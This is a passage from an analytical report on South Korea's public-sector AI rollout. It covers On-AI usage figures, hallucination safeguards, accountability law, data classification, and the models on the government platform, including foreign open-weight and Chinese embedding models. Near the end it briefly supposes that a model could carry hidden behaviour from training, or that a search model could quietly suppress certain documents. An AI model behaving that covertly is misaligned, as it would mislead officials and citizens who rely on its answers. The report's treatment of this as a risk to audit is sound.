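Some officials also build their own tools. Since July 2026 MOIS and NIA have run a pilot called the AI Government Lab, where staff of public bodies use AI coding tools to develop services and can share them with other agencies. According to 강's *“공무원 AI 개발 실험 넘어 행정 현장으로”* (2026), the two organisations want the lab fully running by the second half of 2027, with security and quality checks before a tool spreads.

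### How many officials use On-AI

On-AI spread quickly in the second half of 2026. Nine central agencies had finished introducing it by 21 July, rising to 20 in September and 25 by 13 October. The ministry's work report, 행정안전부 (2026), repeats the target of 47 by December. To meet it, MOIS had to add 22 agencies in about 11 weeks, almost one and a half times the pace of the previous 12 weeks, when it added 16.

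About 33,300 people used On-AI each month in the 20 agencies that had it in September. 최 takes this figure from data that MOIS gave to Park Jeong-hyeon, a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party, and adds that the usage rate was 70 to 80 percent, depending on the agency. If that rate is the share of staff who used the system in a month, the 20 agencies had about 42,000 to 48,000 potential users. The 33,300 users are less than 5 percent of the 700,000 civil servants Naver Cloud hopes to reach.

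A figure published in October put the average weekly access rate at MOIS, the ministry in charge of On-AI, at only about 40 percent, according to 이데일리's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026). The figure also came from ministry data, which MOIS had given to the opposition lawmaker Kim Sun-min.

The two rates may be consistent. If a random 40 percent of staff logged in each week, about 87 percent would log in at least once over four weeks. A monthly rate of 70 to 80 percent would then mean that largely the same people log in every week, while a fifth or more of staff do not open the system at all. Usage at MOIS may also be below average. That would be a bad sign, because its staff have had longer than most to get used to On-AI and the ministry has strong reasons to encourage them to use it.

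These figures do not show how many officials use the language model. On-AI includes a messenger, shared documents and online meetings, so someone who logs in only to read a message may count as a user. The number of people who ask the AI for something in a given week, and how many of its drafts they keep, would be more informative. On-AI's numbers also do not measure use of the common platform, which seems to have no published user count.

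Measurements of time savings are also missing. 최 writes that the government manages On-AI mainly by tracking usage and has no system for evaluating the results of AI across government. Some individual projects have targets, such as the Ministry of Personnel Management's plan to use AI agents in review work and cut processing time by at least 30 percent. In a report of 30 November 2026, the OECD warned governments that completing individual tasks faster does not necessarily make a whole organisation more productive, and advised them to record their performance before introducing AI. Park praised the government's efforts but called a proper evaluation system urgent.

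The gradual introduction of On-AI offered an easy way to get such evidence. In October, 25 of the planned 47 central agencies had the system and 22 did not. MOIS could have picked a task that all of them do, such as answering civil petitions, and compared how response times and the number of corrected replies changed in the two groups. The comparison would have been imperfect because the agencies that joined early may have been more enthusiastic. Once all 47 have On-AI, the programme will have no central agencies without it to use for comparison.

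## Reliability, control of data and the choice of models

The pilots' published results are mostly counts of users, queries and agencies. No error rates or test scores seem to be public for any pilot. The OECD's 99.9 percent figure is for a separate procurement tool.

The error that officials have most reason to fear is an invented law or court ruling in an official decision. Such an error may come from a foreign chatbot on the public internet, in which case it would not be evidence about HyperCLOVA X or the common platform. According to the OECD, MOIS had already published a guide to the safe use of ChatGPT for civil servants in 2023, two years before the platform's pilot began.

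The government's most direct response to this risk is an "AI law assistant", which it opened to all civil servants as a pilot on 14 July 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *공무원이 직접 만든 'AI 법령 비서' 시범 개시*, explains that officials built the assistant in about a month and that it uses the platform's existing collection of legal documents. Its answers count as material for an interim review, not as a final legal judgement. This rule is sensible, but a month leaves little time for lawyers to check a large sample of answers before release.

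Naver Cloud similarly says that the AI search in Naver Works reduces the risk of hallucination because it draws on government and public data and links to the source pages, according to Money Today's *Even in government ministries with separated work networks*.

### What the safeguards can catch

Source links work well against invented rulings, which have nothing to link to, but they help much less when the model has misread a real one. For example, a draft letter might cite a real ruling on unfair dismissal and tell a worker at a four-person shop that it protects her, although Korea's main rules on unfair dismissal generally apply only to workplaces with at least five employees. The link would open the judgment, and the official would have to read far enough to notice that the employer in that case had forty staff.

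Evaluation sets show how often a model fails on questions with known answers, but they can easily miss rare errors. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 answers, a test of 300 questions will show no such mistake about 74 percent of the time. At that rate, if On-AI's 33,300 monthly users in September had each asked ten questions, about 333 of the answers that month would have contained a serious mistake. Evaluation questions also go out of date when the law changes. A model's score will be too high if its developer trained it on similar questions, so NIA needs to keep the evaluation items well apart from the instruction examples it supplies for training.

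Human review can catch both kinds of error if the reviewer knows the subject and has time. After thirty good drafts in a row, most people will read the next one less carefully. If 2 percent of drafts were wrong and officials caught three quarters of the errors, one letter in 200 would go out with a mistake. MOIS could measure the catch rate by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many of them officials find.

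### Who answers for a mistake

The amended act on AI and data-based administration, in force since 28 August 2026, leaves final authority and responsibility with the agency that uses AI for a policy or decision. Agencies must consider privacy, bias and transparency, and a senior officer in each must oversee training data and AI risks. The act also introduced an ethics standard and an impact assessment, in which an agency examines how a service could affect people's basic rights before launching it. ZDNet Korea describes these provisions in *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나* (2026).

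Kim In-tae, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, thinks this is not enough. The Herald Business article *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (2026) sets out his objections. Agencies can skip the assessment for national security and defence, and for simple, repetitive or minor matters. The head of the agency decides whether an exemption applies, and must consult the interior minister but need not follow the minister's view. The defence ministry's building-law assistant might be exempt on the first ground, although it deals with permits and complaints, and a certificate service might be exempt on the second.

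Kim In-tae also objects that the assessment concentrates on the time before launch, although a system's data, users and performance change afterwards. The act also gives people no sufficiently clear way to demand an explanation, object to an AI judgement or have a person review the case. They can presumably still appeal an official decision in the usual ways, but a worker who loses a wage complaint because an AI summary left out her employer's promise may never learn that there was a summary. Kim In-tae wants the law to spell out these rights for decisions that seriously affect people. Speakers at an administrative law society's meeting on 1 September made much the same demand, according to the Electronic Times article *“공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야”* (2026).

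MOIS has filled some of the gaps. It published the public-sector ethics standard in October but was still preparing the impact assessment on 10 November, according to 강 (2026), in *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련*. By then the act had been in force for more than ten weeks, and more agencies had started using On-AI during that time. The ethics standard is separate from the national AI ethics principles that MSIT announced in August, which address government, developers, users and society as a whole (정 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*).

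The OECD's outside assessment is more favourable. Korea ranked first of 33 countries for government AI maturity in 2023, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. The index measures whether a government has strategies, oversight bodies and transparency tools, and how widely it uses AI. It does not measure whether the systems give correct answers, and the score predates the eight projects of 2024.

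The same review found that several of the policies meant to keep public-sector AI safe were not binding, and that Korea, unlike the United States, had no complete, up-to-date public list of its government AI projects. MOIS has since issued a rule that addresses the second point. It requires an annual list of the AI services that 1,091 public bodies have built, bought or subscribed to. The first list is due in December 2026 and will include the names of the models. It would be much more useful if MOIS also asked for each service's test results.

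### Where the data goes

When the DPG committee was considering a single government model in March 2024, The Asia Business Daily reported concerns that ministries would have to give sensitive documents to private AI companies. The common platform reduces this problem by running the companies' models inside the separated government network, so an official can ask about a draft tax reform without sending the draft to an outside server.

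Network separation used to make it hard for central ministries to adopt private cloud services, because their systems connect to the national administrative network. The state data centre in Daegu now has a public-private partnership zone where ministries can use private services that meet the security standards, according to Bizhankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026).

The newer National Network Security Framework (N2SF) sorts information by how sensitive it is. The 국가인공지능전략위원회, the National AI Strategy Committee, described the three classes in its February 2026 plan:

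- Classified (C) data stays in government or other public data centres.
- Sensitive (S) data moves to private clouds.
- Open (O) data also moves to private clouds.

The committee's task force recommended that the state directly control security and access for classified data, and that private clouds storing other data have a government security certificate. A press release would be classed as open, while a petition describing someone's illness would presumably be classed as sensitive. The petition could then be stored in a company's data centre, so the 2024 concern partly remains.

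The task force behind these recommendations included executives from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which all sell cloud services and stand to gain from the advice. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since the state's own data centre had just burned and the companies know how to run one. The National Intelligence Service, which is responsible for the security rules, told the task force to limit itself to a general direction and leave cloud security policy to the national security bodies.

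Much depends on how officials apply the classes. The intelligence service was due to finish a classification guide by November 2026. Even with a good guide, individually harmless documents about a military base's deliveries may together reveal sensitive information, and a language model is good at combining them. The classes mainly determine where data is stored, so the platform will need separate access controls if agencies are to search each other's documents. Without them, a clerk in one ministry may get an answer from another ministry's personnel files.

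The rules on what officials may type into the platform are less clear. Besides the ChatGPT guide, the OECD lists security guidelines from the intelligence service and guidelines on hyperscale AI from the DPG committee. Neither the OECD's summary of them nor the strategy committee's plan lists what officials may and may not enter into the platform. A ban on entering any personal data would make the platform of little use to a welfare official, whose cases are about individual people.

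It is also unclear whether Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud are allowed to train their models on what officials enter. A closed network makes it harder for a company to copy data unnoticed, but a supplier could still tune a model on government documents inside the network and later ask to take the tuned model out. That model may reproduce passages from the documents. The contracts should therefore cover tuned models and usage logs as well as the documents.

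The rule for "AI for All", MSIT's free AI service for citizens, is more explicit. An MSIT official said that the companies may use people's data to improve the service if users consent or the companies remove identifying details, and that the companies are responsible for storing the data (안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*). These terms may be acceptable when a citizen asks about a train ticket, but a civil servant can't consent on behalf of the people named in a case file.

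In August 2026 the National Assembly also amended the privacy law, making it easier to use personal data for developing AI. Developers may use lawfully collected data if the project meets a public or social need and pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be enough. The Personal Information Protection Commission must approve each use, according to MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026).

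Vendors offer filters as further protection. At a public AI expo in June, the IT company LG CNS presented one system that uses a separate AI model to judge whether a request is risky, and another that finds and masks sensitive information. Such filters can stop an official from pasting in a list of resident registration numbers by mistake, but if they are too strict, they will also mask the diagnosis that decides whether someone gets a disability benefit. An industry participant at the expo argued that institutions also need to record which question an official asked, which model answered and what data it used. Without that record, an agency could not find the other letters affected by a faulty answer.

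The second phase will make these controls more important because it connects the administrative network to the internet. Naver's AI search already sends requests to an outside service, and a search term can be sensitive even if no document leaves the network. If a competition official searches for two companies and the word "cartel", the query alone could reveal an investigation. NIA wants the contractor to follow the N2SF guidelines, analyse logs on both sides of the connection and look for threats. These measures should help detect attacks, but they might not catch an ordinary search that reveals too much.

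### The models on the platform

In October 2026 MSIT gave Kim Jang-gyeom, a lawmaker of the opposition People Power Party, a list of the platform's language models. 서 (2026) published the models' names in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*.

| Platform | Korean models | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | Solar Open 2 (Upstage), Samsung LLM (Samsung Electronics) | Gemma 4 Vision (Google), GPT-OSS (OpenAI), Llama 3.3 (Meta) |
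| Naver Cloud | HCX-GOV-Think (Naver), K-EXAONE (LG AI Research) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), LLM42-Gemma4 and LLM42-Translate Gemma (based on Google's Gemma), GPT-OSS (OpenAI) |

The list has 11 entries but ten different models, because GPT-OSS is on both platforms. Four of the models are Korean and six are foreign. HCX-GOV-Think belongs to the HyperCLOVA X family, so the list includes two of the three model families from the early pilots, but not KT's Mi:dm.

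Two months earlier, ZDNet Korea had put the number of models at about 30. That figure covered several kinds of generative models, including image and reasoning models, while the October list was of language models. This probably explains part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, since the October list also includes a vision model. ZDNet Korea's figure may also count several versions of the same model.

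Kim Jang-gyeom says the government is inconsistent. It set up a national contest for independent Korean foundation models, with state-funded GPUs, to reduce dependence on foreign AI. In January 2026, he says, the government eliminated Naver Cloud from the contest because its entry used weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yet he sees no rule that gives Korean models priority on the platform civil servants use every day. *공무원 AI 플랫폼 탑재 LLM, 국산 4종·외산 6종…삼성SDS·네이버 구축* (남, 2026) reports his criticism and the replies.

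The elimination does not show that every Naver model contains foreign weights. An MSIT official said in July that a company's current model could still count as Korean for AI for All after the company left the contest, if the model met the independence criteria. Naver Cloud's position is still awkward, because at its August seminar it advertised domestic control from infrastructure to model as protection against American or Chinese restrictions, but four of the six models on its part of the common platform are foreign.

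An industry source quoted by both 서 and 남 agreed that Korean models were preferable but said they could not realistically replace the foreign ones yet. Another told 서 that drafting, searching and translation may each need a different model. These are reasonable arguments, but a company that already supplies foreign models has an interest in making them. The government could test both claims by publishing the missing evaluation scores and the share of requests that goes to each model. If officials sent nine requests in ten to HCX-GOV-Think, for example, the six foreign models would matter much less.

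In reply, the government says it will add the Korean models that pass the contest's second evaluation and then expand their use. At the end of September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, denied that the contest was about to end and said the country should also try to build frontier AI, as the Electronic Times reported in *배경훈 부총리 “독파모 계속된다…프런티어 AI에도 도전”* (2026).

The government has been much stricter with AI for All. At least 80 percent of the models used must be Korean, and bidders score higher for exceeding that share, according to the Electronic Times in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로* (2026). A similar quota for the platform would guarantee Korean developers more business, but officials might have to use a worse model for some tasks.

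### What the models cost

MSIT did not disclose what the government pays for each model, either per token (a small piece of text that a model processes) or as a flat rate. Kim Jang-gyeom's office says this makes it impossible to compare the models' value for money. The office is particularly concerned about Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose long reasoning can use a lot of computing power.

A model's size is a poor guide to its price. Nemotron has 550 billion parameters and Solar Open 2 has 250 billion, but both use only some of them for each piece of text. The machines still have to hold all the parameters in memory, which takes about 550 gigabytes for Nemotron at one byte per parameter. Operators can switch off Nemotron's reasoning for simple requests. Without knowing the prices and settings, nobody outside the government can tell whether Nemotron is needlessly expensive or a reasonable choice for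 a few hard tasks. Agencies also need this information because they pay according to use.

### Foreign models on a closed network

A foreign model on a closed network gives its operator more control than a foreign chatbot on the internet. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, as are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. The operator runs GPT-OSS on machines in Korea, so OpenAI does not receive the questions and cannot switch off a copy already installed. ChatGPT processes each request on servers outside the user's control, often abroad, where the provider's terms and foreign law may apply.

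The government still depends partly on the foreign company, which decides whether to release the weights of its next model and under what licence. A model may also have picked up biases or hidden behaviour in training, and these remain in the weights. Running the model on a closed network stops it from sending data out but does not make its answers more accurate.

The same distinction applies to BGE-M3, a Chinese model that converts documents and questions into numbers for the platform's search and does not write text. Its developer, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is subject to US export controls. MSIT replied that the model runs inside the separated administrative network and that it had reviewed its functions, performance and security. As 남 points out, the export controls do not mean the model contains anything malicious, but the criteria for the security review still matter.

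BGE-M3 could do harm without sending anything to China, for example by making certain documents hard to find. MSIT could check for this by running the same searches with a second model and comparing the results. Replacing BGE-M3 would take more work, because different models convert documents into incompatible sets of numbers, so the platform would have to convert every document again. Once the second phase connects the network to the internet, MSIT will no longer be able to rely on network separation alone to answer concerns about the model.
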